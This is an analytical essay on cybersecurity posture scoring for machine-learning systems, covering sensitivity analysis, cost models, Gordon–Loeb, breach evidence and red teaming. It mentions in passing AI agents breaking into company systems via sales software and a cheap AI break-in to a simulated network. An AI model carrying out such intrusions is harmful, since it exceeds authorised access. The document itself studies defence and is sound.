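Bitton and colleagues say that MulVAL "requires high maintenance". It can read known software flaws from public databases and get network details from scanning tools, but somebody has to write a rule for each new kind of attack. The rule for the querying attack has five preconditions and the one for poisoning has ten, including that the attacker can write to the training data and its labels and that the company keeps retraining the model.

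The bank would also have to describe its own systems in the same detail, including where it stores each dataset, which programs transform it and which models use it. Any change to a firewall or a data source could open or close a path. Bitton and colleagues kept their example readable by limiting it to one goal and two techniques, but a graph of a whole bank would be far larger. Some of the 2020 factors, such as staff awareness and clear responsibilities, would be hard to include because they affect many steps slightly rather than blocking any single one.

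An attack graph therefore seems worth the effort for the few assets that could ruin the organisation, and probably not for the rest. Even a rough sketch on paper would show an assessor which controls guard separate routes and which sit in sequence on the same route. The bank might find that four of its best-rated controls all protect the main route into the payment system, while only a control rated 0.1 stands between a supplier's login and the training data.

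## Sensitivity analysis and spending advice

A finished assessment should help an organisation decide which ratings to check most carefully and what to pay for next. To identify those ratings, the 2020 framework offers a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs of a calculation to see how far the result moves. It also offers two cost equations to guide spending.

### Varying one score at a time

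In step 6 of their method, Breier and colleagues vary each factor's implementation score separately and plot total coverage. Each plot must be a straight line because total coverage is a weighted sum, in which each factor's score is multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the slope of the factor's line.

A factor's slope is the sum, across all assets, of the factor's relative weight for each asset multiplied by that asset's share of value. The slopes aren't printed in the paper, but they can be calculated from its equations after correcting the errors in the printed weights.

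| | Load balancer | Data store | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive confidentiality | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Proactive integrity | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Proactive availability | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reactive confidentiality | 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Reactive integrity | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Reactive availability | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 1.74 | 3.02 | 1.18 |

The step therefore only reports the weights back to the assessor and can't show whether they are any good. It is still of some use, because nobody could see a factor's combined weight by looking through hundreds of base weights and mapping strengths. It shows that an error of 0.1 in rating the data store moves the six results by 0.30 in total, while the same error for robust training moves them by 0.12.

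Breier and colleagues conclude from the plots that an organisation concerned with all three attributes should fully implement the data store first, since it has the steepest line. It is also the most expensive control, costing 30,000 units to implement fully, compared with 15,000 for the load balancer and 12,000 for robust training. Per 1,000 units spent on full implementation, the load balancer adds the most to the six results (0.116), followed by the data store (0.101) and robust training (0.098).

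### Varying everything together

Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear calculation. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) call it "perfunctory" for nonlinear ones. They calculate that with ten inputs, the method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

Total coverage is linear in the implementation scores, but not in the base weights or mapping strengths, because Equation 1 divides by a sum that contains them. The effect of a weight also depends on the implementation scores. If all three factors scored 0.5, proactive confidentiality would be 0.50 whatever their weights. An assessor who started from those scores and varied only the weights would wrongly conclude that weights never matter.

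In the worked example, the implementation scores were 1, 0.5 and 0, and coverage for proactive confidentiality was 0.32. The next table shows how much modest errors could change that figure. The error ranges are invented.

| Input | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Data store's implementation score | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Robust training's implementation score | 0 to 0.1 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
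| Data store's base weight | 1 to 3 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Robust training's base weight | 3 to 5 | 0.31 to 0.33 |
| Value of asset 4 | 60 to 90 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| All five together | | 0.21 to 0.46 |

The last row has the widest range, but the score would reach either end only if all five errors pushed it the same way. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range by drawing a random value for each input, recalculating the score and repeating this thousands of times. If all values within each input's range are equally likely and the errors are unrelated, about nine in ten results should fall between 0.27 and 0.40. A board couldn't be sure that it had met a target of 0.3.

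Saltelli and colleagues call this an uncertainty analysis, because it measures how uncertain the result is. A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs cause that uncertainty. Here the data store's rating accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance, so the assessor should check that rating first.

Many researchers still change one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third did this, although few of the models were clearly linear. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing flexible investments, calls it the most common method. The results are easy to interpret because any change must come from the one input that changed. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that researchers may also use the method to avoid reporting an honest range, which may be too wide for the person who commissioned the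 work.

### Ranges in published rankings

Some indices already publish ranges for their rankings. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. An independent check recalculated the ranking with 47 combinations of scaling methods, weights and ways of adding up the scores. Norway ranks first throughout its published interval. China ranks 42nd, with an interval from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with an interval from 48th to 79th.

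Those intervals leave out the assumptions that change the ranking most. They cover only linear scaling and arithmetic averages, and they drop each country's best and worst result. In the check, geometric averages, which give less credit for strength in one area when another is weak, changed countries' ranks the most. An organisation that published a range for its security score could easily make the same exclusions and look more certain than it should.

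When *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) varied weights, data and scaling together in 1,000 simulations, the weights were the main source of uncertainty. The overall ranking barely changed, with a correlation above 0.95 in every run. A stable ranking wouldn't help an organisation that scores only itself against a fixed target.

### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, apply Monte Carlo simulation to AI risk scores. They sort more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and score each group from 0 to 1, with higher scores for greater risk. The score is a weighted sum:

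0.35 × U + 0.15 × C + 0.15 × G + 0.10 × T + 0.10 × E + 0.15 × R

U combines likelihood and impact. The other five inputs rate how sensitive the setting is (C), how much regulation applies (G), how exposed the technology is (T), how exposed the deployment is (E) and how much risk remains after safeguards (R).

For prompt injection in a public chatbot, U is 0.909 and the score is 0.756. The simulation slightly varies likelihood, impact and the five other ratings in each of 1,000 runs. The median score is 0.755, 90% of scores are below 0.771 and the standard deviation is 0.012. Since scores from 0.70 to 0.84 count as high risk, rating errors of the assumed size would hardly ever move prompt injection into another category.

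The simulation can't validate the size of those errors. The spreads that Muhammad and colleagues chose for the five ratings would produce a standard deviation of 0.010 on their own, so the narrow result mostly reflects their assumptions. If assessors disagreed as often as the two who rated KServe and vLLM, the range could be much wider.

It also doesn't test the weights, which stay fixed in every run. With equal weights, prompt injection would score 0.71 and only just count as high risk. "UI-induced overtrust", in which an interface makes answers look more reliable than they are, would rise from 0.44 to 0.56, moving from low to moderate risk. Its likelihood rating is 0, so its score comes entirely from the other five ratings.

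The paper's reported results also conflict with its formula. Lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 reportedly raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula the score should fall by 0.0075. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally carry the uncertainty in subjective ratings through the whole calculation. Even if they did, a simulation could show only how the formula behaves, not whether high-scoring vulnerabilities do more harm.

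### What a partly finished control costs

The 2020 framework's spending advice starts with Equation 6, which estimates the cost of a control from its implementation score S and its full price Y:

cost = ((2S − 1)³ + 1) × Y ÷ 2

| Implementation score | Share of full price | Share of price ÷ score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24% | 2.44 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 0.75 |
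| 0.90 | 76% | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

Costs rise quickly at first, level off in the middle and rise quickly again near the end. This seems plausible for some controls, such as a monitoring system that is expensive to install, cheap to extend to most machines and hard to extend to the last few old ones. But Breier and colleagues give no data to support it, and the middle is implausibly cheap. Raising the data store from 0.4 to 0.6 would cost 240 units out of 30,000.

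The goal in Equation 7 is to choose the implementation scores that minimise the total cost of all controls divided by the total coverage they provide.

### Why the answer is about three quarters

For a single control, coverage is its combined weight *w* times S. Multiplying out Equation 6 gives a cost of Y × S × (4S² − 6S + 3). Dividing by coverage cancels one S:

ratio = (Y ÷ *w*) × (4S² − 6S + 3)

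The price and the weight only scale the result. The expression in the second pair of brackets is lowest at S = 0.75, so the advice is to implement the control to 0.75 whether it costs £1,000 or £1 million and whether it is vital or nearly useless.

This result comes entirely from the assumed cost curve. If cost rose in proportion to the implementation score, the ratio would be the same at every level. If each improvement cost more than the last from the start, the lowest possible level would have the best ratio.

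With several controls, the best scores can differ slightly from 0.75. In their example, Breier and colleagues count all six coverage results and require every control to score at least 0.1. They report 0.8 for the load balancer and 0.7 for the other two controls, which is what a search in steps of 0.1 would find. A more exact calculation from their formulas gives 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74. The load balancer scores highest because it costs the least relative to its weight, but the advice is nearly the same for all three controls.

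### The minimum of 0.1

The best solution depends on the minimum of 0.1. Without it, the best solution is to implement the load balancer to 0.75 and skip the other two. The ratio is then about 6,470 units per point of coverage, against 7,195 for the best mix of all three. (In steps of 0.1, the figures are 6,560 and 7,260.) Confidentiality and integrity would have no protection before or after an incident.

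The same would happen with 31 controls. Separately, the three controls have best ratios of 6,470, 7,440 and 7,650. The ratio for any combination is an average of its controls' separate ratios, weighted by the coverage each provides, so no combination can have a better ratio than its best control. Without a minimum, Equation 7 always selects a single control, unless two tie for the best ratio.

The minimum changes this because the first tenth of a control costs 24% of its full price. Once the organisation has to pay that, it can reach 0.75 for only another 32%. Even a minimum of 0.02 would give the same result as 0.1. With a minimum of 0.01, robust training would stay at 0.01 while the other two controls rose to about 0.75. An organisation could therefore get quite different advice by changing a number it probably chose without much thought.

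### Comparing the next gain with its cost

Equation 7 uses each asset's share of total value, so a firm with £1 million at stake gets the same advice as one with £1 billion. A low cost per point of coverage therefore doesn't mean the coverage is worth buying, or that the organisation has bought enough.

Economists would compare marginal benefit with marginal cost, so the organisation would keep spending as long as the next improvement is worth more than it costs. Suppose the organisation could put a price on one point of coverage, meaning a rise from 0 to 1 in any of the six results. With the paper's cost curve, the best implementation scores would be as follows.

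| Value of one point | Load balancer | Data store | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 31,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under this rule, an organisation might spend nothing, buy one control or finish all three, depending on what is at stake. It should consider the return on the whole project as well as on the next small step. The paper's cost curve is steep at first, so an organisation that stopped after a poor return on the first tenth would miss the middle, where progress costs less.

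Minimum levels are easier to use because the organisation doesn't have to put a price on coverage. Under the paper's formulas, the cheapest way to get at least 0.5 in all six results is to set the load balancer to 0.53 and the data store to 0.79, and leave out robust training. That would cost about 25,500 units, compared with about 31,500 for the published mix. But asset 1 would score only 0.13 for proactive confidentiality, because robust training has most of the weight there. The organisation could avoid this by setting minimums for valuable assets before looking for the cheapest solution.

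### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known economic model of security spending replaces coverage with expected loss. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published it in 2002. *v* is the chance of a breach without new spending, *L* is the loss if one happens and B(*z*) is the chance that remains after spending an extra amount *z*. The net benefit of the spending is:

(*v* − B(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

The best amount to spend is the one at which another pound reduces expected loss by exactly one pound. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, list the Gordon-Loeb model's assumptions about breaches. Invulnerable information stays invulnerable, spending nothing leaves the chance of a breach unchanged, and each extra pound reduces that chance by less than the one before. The Gordon-Loeb model also assumes a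 single period and an organisation that cares only about average losses, so a certain loss of £1 million is as bad as a 1% chance of losing £100 million.

The two banks in the opening example both scored 0.8, but their expected annual losses were £300,000 and £6 million. Suppose spending £100,000 would halve either bank's chance of a breach, and £200,000 would cut it to a third of its current level. If the pattern continues, so that B(*z*) = *v* ÷ (1 + 10*z*) with *z* in millions of pounds, Bank A should spend about £73,000 and Bank B about £675,000.

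Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of B(*z*), the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This ceiling on new spending would be £110,000 for Bank A and £2.2 million for Bank B, and both banks in this example should stay well below it.

The model doesn't always allocate the most money to the most vulnerable asset. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a fictional manufacturer whose datasets would each cost between $20 million and $100 million to lose. Among those worth $100 million, one with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. The example assumes that spending reduces risk faster for the more vulnerable dataset. The first million cuts its expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, but the fourth saves only about $0.6 million. *Coordination in Network Security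 Games* (2012) points out that, under other assumptions, a very vulnerable dataset may not be worth protecting at all.

### When the ceiling fails

Later mathematicians extended the 37% result to many other forms of B(*z*), but *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that it can fail for others. One reason is that attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the original model often recommends spending too little. The best amount to spend can then be as high as the entire potential loss, perhaps because a strong enough defence deters the attacker.

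The timing of spending can matter too. Callegaro and colleagues assume that one attack makes others more likely for a while, as when criminals rush to exploit a newly discovered flaw. In their simulations, adjusting the budget in response to each attack works better than keeping it fixed. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) allows for sudden changes in technology, which could make it sensible to spend less now.

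Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou have applied the model to attacks that use AI. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that they still recommend a general limit of 37%, with regular updates as threats change. They list the "extreme uncertainty" in the chance of a breach among the main difficulties, along with the size of catastrophic losses and the effect of spending. The basic model leaves out harm to customers and other firms, so a bank that followed it would probably spend too little from society's point of view.

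Breier and colleagues avoid these estimates, which makes their method easier to use, but its advice is not tied to what the organisation could lose. A bank can use ranges for the estimates. If Bank A puts the chance of a successful attack between 5% and 20% and the loss between £1 million and £9 million, its expected loss is between £50,000 and £1.8 million, and the ceiling on spending is between about £18,000 and £660,000. That range is too wide to set a budget, but if the model's assumptions hold, it is enough to reject a proposal to spend £1 million.

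## Whether a higher score means fewer breaches

To base a security budget on expected losses, a bank has to know how much its spending lowers the chance of a breach. A posture score could help if organisations with higher scores went on to have fewer breaches. Breier and colleagues did not test this, and agreement between experts on the weights can't show whether it is true.

### What a proper test would need

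Researchers would have to compare many organisations' scores with what happened to them afterwards. They would need four things.

1. **Scores from before the breaches.** A firm often repairs its controls after a breach, and an assessor who knows about the breach may rate them more harshly. A later score could mislead in either direction.
2. **Comparable organisations.** Otherwise, a difference in breaches could come from something other than security.
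3. **Reliable reports of breaches.** A firm that keeps quiet about a breach, or never notices it, would count as a success.
4. **New organisations for the test.** Weights chosen to fit the breaches at 500 firms will match those firms partly by luck, so the test has to use other firms.

Scores are also unreliable if companies misreport them, as one defence contractor did when it reported 104 instead of −142.

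Testing whether higher scores mean fewer breaches would require a large study. Suppose 4% of low-scoring firms and 2% of high-scoring firms have a breach each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 firms in each group. If breaches were ten times rarer, as attacks on models may be, they would need about 11,700 in each.

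### Why well-protected firms can have more breaches

Large firms tend to have better security than small ones, but they also have more computers, staff and suppliers for an attacker to target. In this invented example, firms with higher scores have fewer breaches than other firms of similar size, but more breaches when firms of all sizes are compared together.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
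| Large firms | 64 of 800 breached (8%) | 24 of 200 breached (12%) |
| Small firms | 2 of 200 breached (1%) | 16 of 800 breached (2%) |
| All firms | 66 of 1,000 breached (6.6%) | 40 of 1,000 breached (4%) |

The overall comparison is misleading because firm size confounds it. Most of the high-scoring firms are large, and size affects both the score and the number of breaches.

Attractiveness to criminals has the same effect. A bank holds more worth stealing than a library with the same number of computers, so it probably spends more on security.

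Differences in how well firms detect attacks distort breach counts. Suppose 4% of high-scoring firms and 6% of low-scoring firms have a breach, but the high-scoring firms notice 90% of their breaches and the low-scoring firms only 40%. The reported rates would be 3.6% and 2.4%, so the high-scoring firms would wrongly appear to be breached more often.

These distortions occur in real data. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) show that simple statistics can make it look as if more security spending, or even applying updates, goes with more break-ins. They also report that once researchers account for threats and exposure, measures of security help explain who gets compromised, especially in studies that use several measures.

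Researchers can easily compare firms of similar size, but it is much harder to measure how attractive a firm is to criminals. An insurer that could afford to install a control for only 1,000 of its 2,000 clients could avoid this problem by choosing them at random. Any large difference in later claims between the two groups would then probably come from the control.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

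*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) comes fairly close to the test described above, though it doesn't use a posture score. The researchers collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network without its cooperation. Five were signs of poor management, such as the share of the organisation's websites with untrusted security certificates. Most of the rest came from public blacklists and tracked how many of its computers were sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks.

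The researchers then took more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a classifier on the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones, using measurements taken before each incident. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those with none on record. On the largest set of incidents, it did about as well when forecasting up to a year ahead.

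Even at those rates, most of the organisations the classifier flagged would not have a breach, because breaches are uncommon. If 100 of 10,000 organisations had a breach in a year, the classifier would flag 90 of them along with 990 others, so only about 8% of the flagged organisations would have a breach. The classifier would still be useful to an insurer, since a flagged organisation would be roughly 74 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one. But a flag would be poor evidence that any single supplier is unsafe.

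The comparison group is also a weakness. Liu and colleagues chose organisations at random from a table that divides the internet into 2.9 million sets of addresses, most of which presumably belong to organisations too obscure for a breach to make the news. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise newsworthy organisations. Network size, one of its inputs, accounted for about 10% of the inputs' total importance. Some victims didn't have their own network. When someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the measurements covered the hosting company's whole network.

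Used alone, the five signs of poor management were the weakest group of predictors. The strongest group was statistics on how malicious activity rose and fell. Within that group, the length and frequency of bad periods mattered about twice as much as the amount of activity. Length and frequency probably reflect how quickly an organisation cleans up infected machines, which suggests that an assessor could learn more from how long staff take to fix problems than from whether a procedure exists.

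Fixing a problem that predicts breaches does not necessarily prevent them. Untrusted certificates were the most important sign of poor management, perhaps because they reveal neglected websites. A company could replace its certificates in a day and get a better forecast without making the rest of the site any harder to break into.

The US National Science Foundation and Department of Homeland Security helped fund the research, and two of the researchers were affiliated with the company QuadMetrics. The researchers suggest using such forecasts to vet suppliers and set insurance terms.

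### What insurers' claims show

Insurers know which clients made a claim and often which controls those clients reported. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) combined clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of the company's US claims data. Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker and consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in advising clients on controls.

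For each control, the analysts divided the rate of claims and reported incidents among firms without the control by the rate among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or reported incident.

| Control | Firms that have it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Tools that restrict administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
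| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 53% | 1.57 |

The ratio of 5.58 for hardening is uncertain because only 4% of firms lacked it. If 1,000 firms had answered, 40 would have lacked hardening. With a claim rate of 5% among the other 960, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about 11 claims among the 40. Three fewer claims would have lowered the ratio to 4, and three more would have raised it to 7.

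The order of the two rows on fixing flaws is surprising, since critical flaws are more dangerous. A likely explanation is that a firm that fixes even the less serious flaws within a week has an unusually well-run IT department, which prevents breaches in many other ways too.

Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately and warns against multiplying the ratios. Firms with one good control usually have others, so multiplying the first three ratios would overstate the benefit by suggesting that a firm with all three controls is 36 times safer than a firm with none. For the same reason, an assessor shouldn't use these ratios as base weights.

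Two of the ratios for multi-factor authentication were below 1. Firms that required it for all administrator accounts were about 18% more likely to report a claim or incident than those that did not. The control is unlikely to have caused this. Firms that expected attacks may have been more likely to adopt it, or some may have adopted it after an attack but before answering the questionnaire. Firms that required it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

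Multi-factor authentication looks much more effective in studies of individual accounts than in studies of whole organisations. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to American insurance regulators, cites research in which it was associated with a 98.56% reduction in break-ins to accounts whose passwords had leaked. Seymour and Woods suggest that it protects single accounts very well but is less effective across an organisation. An attacker needs only one account that the firm forgot to protect, or a way in that doesn't use a password.

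Seymour and Woods list seven studies by insurers and the companies that scan networks for them. They also cite a 2024 report by the insurer Coalition, which found that businesses with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were 4.7 times as likely to make a claim. But criminals may target such devices because they are common rather than especially weak. When insurers find a dangerous product, they also turn away its users or demand extra controls, so the effect may shrink in later years.

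The studies do agree on some points. Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed academic and industry research in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* and found that reducing what attackers can reach from the internet and fixing flaws quickly were consistently the most effective measures. Both have ties to Coalition, which sells insurance that includes scanning clients' networks for such problems, but other companies' studies also support the result on fixing flaws.

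Marsh McLennan also tested actual security ratings by comparing Bitsight's, which measure companies' security from outside, with security events at 365,000 companies. It found a statistically significant link. With that many companies, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that the ratings contain some information about security events than that a higher rating makes a company much safer.

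Insurers' more recent work has the same difficulty with cause and effect. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) describes a study by the company's research centre. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that firms that rehearsed their response to an incident were 13% less likely to have a material one. Rehearsals might help staff stop a small intrusion before it leads to a claim, though they can't stop an attacker getting in. Firms that rehearse may also be more careful in general, which could explain the difference.

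Seymour and Woods point out that a correlation is enough for an insurer that only sets prices. But an insurer that offers a discount for installing a control needs to know that the control causes the reduction in claims, and so does a board deciding whether to buy it.

### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of control, including firewalls, malware protection and prompt updates. In October 2024 the minister for cyber security announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* quotes the minister as saying "We can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

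The impact evaluation that the UK government published the same day doesn't prove it. Pye Tait Consulting, which the government paid for the study, surveyed 606 current or former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. The consultants did not try to count successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. They asked about confidence instead, and 82% of users were confident the controls were improving their protection.

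The consultants weighted the survey results to make the certified and uncertified organisations similar in size and location, but could not match them in more detail. Only 6% of the uncertified organisations they telephoned took part, and some refused because they didn't want to discuss their security. The evaluation also repeats an earlier official figure, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy.

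Organisations with the same policy can still differ in other ways. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, and such a small group may well be more careful than the rest. The insurance that comes with certification could also affect the figures. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a UK organisation with a turnover under £20 million gets up to £25,000 of cover when it certifies its whole operation. If the official figures include this automatic cover, some organisations may have made no claim because they forgot they had it, while those that bought insurance separately may have expected to need it.

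Still, factors unrelated to the scheme could explain the whole 80% difference only if they led uncertified organisations to make five times as many claims as certified ones. The controls probably do some good, especially as they dealt with almost all the internet-based weaknesses examined in technical tests that the evaluation cites. But the scheme awards only a pass or a fail, so even perfect data on it couldn't show that an organisation with a posture score of 0.8 is safer than one with 0.7.

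### No outcome study for machine learning

No published study appears to have compared AI security ratings with later incidents. Huang and colleagues say that their method leaves out incident rates and that their feasibility levels are not probabilities. Muhammad and colleagues built their scores from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, but those records don't include systems that had the same weaknesses and no incident. The records can be used to identify what goes wrong, but not to estimate how much more often it goes wrong without a given control.

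Surveys of breached companies have the same gap. In IBM's 2025 breach report, 13% of 600 organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure is little evidence that access controls would have prevented these breaches unless we know how many organisations that had no AI breach also lacked the controls.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms have an AI breach, and 97 of the 100 lack access controls. Without knowing how many of the other 9,900 firms also lack access controls, we can't tell whether the controls reduce the risk of a breach, increase it or have no effect.

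| Firms without the controls | Breach rate without them | Breach rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| 9,700 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 9,900 | 0.98% | 3.00% |

The 97% figure is the same in every row, but firms with the controls are far safer than firms without them in the first row, just as safe in the second, and less safe in the third.

IBM's figure also rests on few cases. About 78 organisations had an AI breach, so only about two of them had proper controls. Hindsight may also bias the answers, since a company whose model has been broken into is unlikely to call its access controls "proper". Access controls are still a sensible precaution, because a model that anyone can reach is easier to attack, but the survey can't show how much weight they should have.

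The share of organisations with an AI breach rose from 13% in the 2025 report to more than 20% in the 2026 one. The increase doesn't show that AI security got worse, since organisations also used more AI and the 2026 survey covered only organisations that had a breach of some kind.

The evidence from ordinary security probably also applies to AI risks from faulty cloud settings and stolen passwords. It is much less informative about robust training or checks on labels, which none of these studies measured. Banks may be best placed to study those controls, because they learn about missed fraud when customers complain, and fraud is far more common than reported breaches. Several banks could record their robustness ratings now and compare them with next year's missed fraud, although they would have to separate disguised transactions from the model's ordinary mistakes.

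### Estimating the loss directly

An organisation can also skip the score and estimate its losses. The best-known method is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which Muhammad and colleagues list among the quantitative tools that cybersecurity has embraced. Its basic formula is:

risk = how often a loss happens × how large the loss is

The first part is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The analyst gives a range for each input, and a Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a distribution of possible annual losses. The distribution shows the small chance of a very large loss as well as the average loss.

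Suppose criminals make two serious attempts on Bank A's fraud detector in an average year, and each has a 5% chance of success. That is 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. A successful attack costs £1 million in 70% of cases, £4 million in 25% and £26 million in 5%, an average of £3 million, so the bank's expected annual loss is £300,000.

The bank is considering two controls. A limit on repeated card attempts would halve the chance that an attack succeeds. A cap on total payouts would limit the loss from each attack to £4 million, but would not stop any attacks. If attacks happen independently, the results are as follows.

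| | Neither control | Attempt limit | Payout cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | £300,000 | £150,000 | £190,000 |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 9.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Chance of losing £4 million or more | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Chance of losing £26 million or more | 0.5% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

The attempt limit saves more on average, so it is the better choice for a bank that could survive a £26 million loss, but a smaller bank might prefer the cap. A posture score could not show this trade-off.

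However, these inputs are also guesses by experts. Suppose the bank's specialists think there could be anywhere from one to four attempts a year, each with a 2% to 10% chance of success. The number of successful attacks then ranges from 0.02 to 0.4 a year. Even with the average loss fixed at £3 million, the attempt limit would save between £30,000 and £600,000 a year. If the limit cost £60,000 a year, the bank couldn't be sure it was worth buying.

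I think the guesses in FAIR are still more useful than mapping strengths, because events can prove them wrong. If the specialists predict two attempts a year and the bank records 15, they have to raise their estimate. No event at the bank could show that a mapping strength should have been 3 instead of 4. But estimates of rare losses are harder to check. A bank that expects one successful attack every ten years has a 37% chance of seeing none in a decade, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that its estimate was too high.

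### Attacking the system to check the score

An assessor can gather evidence about a score without waiting years for a breach by using a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers. The assessor should finish the ratings first and keep them from the testers. The testers then try to get past each control, and the assessor compares the results with the ratings.

Suppose the bank has ten controls rated 0.8 or higher and ten rated 0.4 or lower. If the testers get past one of the high-rated controls and eight of the low-rated ones, the ratings contain useful information. If they get past five of the high-rated controls and six of the low-rated ones, the bank should find out what its assessor was measuring, since the high ratings may have gone to controls with good paperwork.

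Researchers could use the same approach to compare organisations. If one team spent a week attacking each of 30 companies, researchers could see whether those with higher scores took longer to break into. Every company would provide a result, whereas in a study of real breaches most companies would go the whole year without one. AI models are also making such tests cheaper, as the $50 break-in to the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network suggests.

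The testers must have roughly the same freedom as real attackers. If they are allowed to attack only the fraud detector, they won't discover that the sales software offers an easier way in. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems through sales software. Testers may also find attacks that no card thief could carry out if they get the model's internal details in advance.

Red-team results can also replace one of the guesses in FAIR. If testers succeed in one of 20 realistic attempts, that supports the 5% chance of success in the example, although with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Red-team tests are run on request, so they don't show how often real attackers try. The number of attempts a year has to come from elsewhere, such as the bank's own records or those of similar banks.
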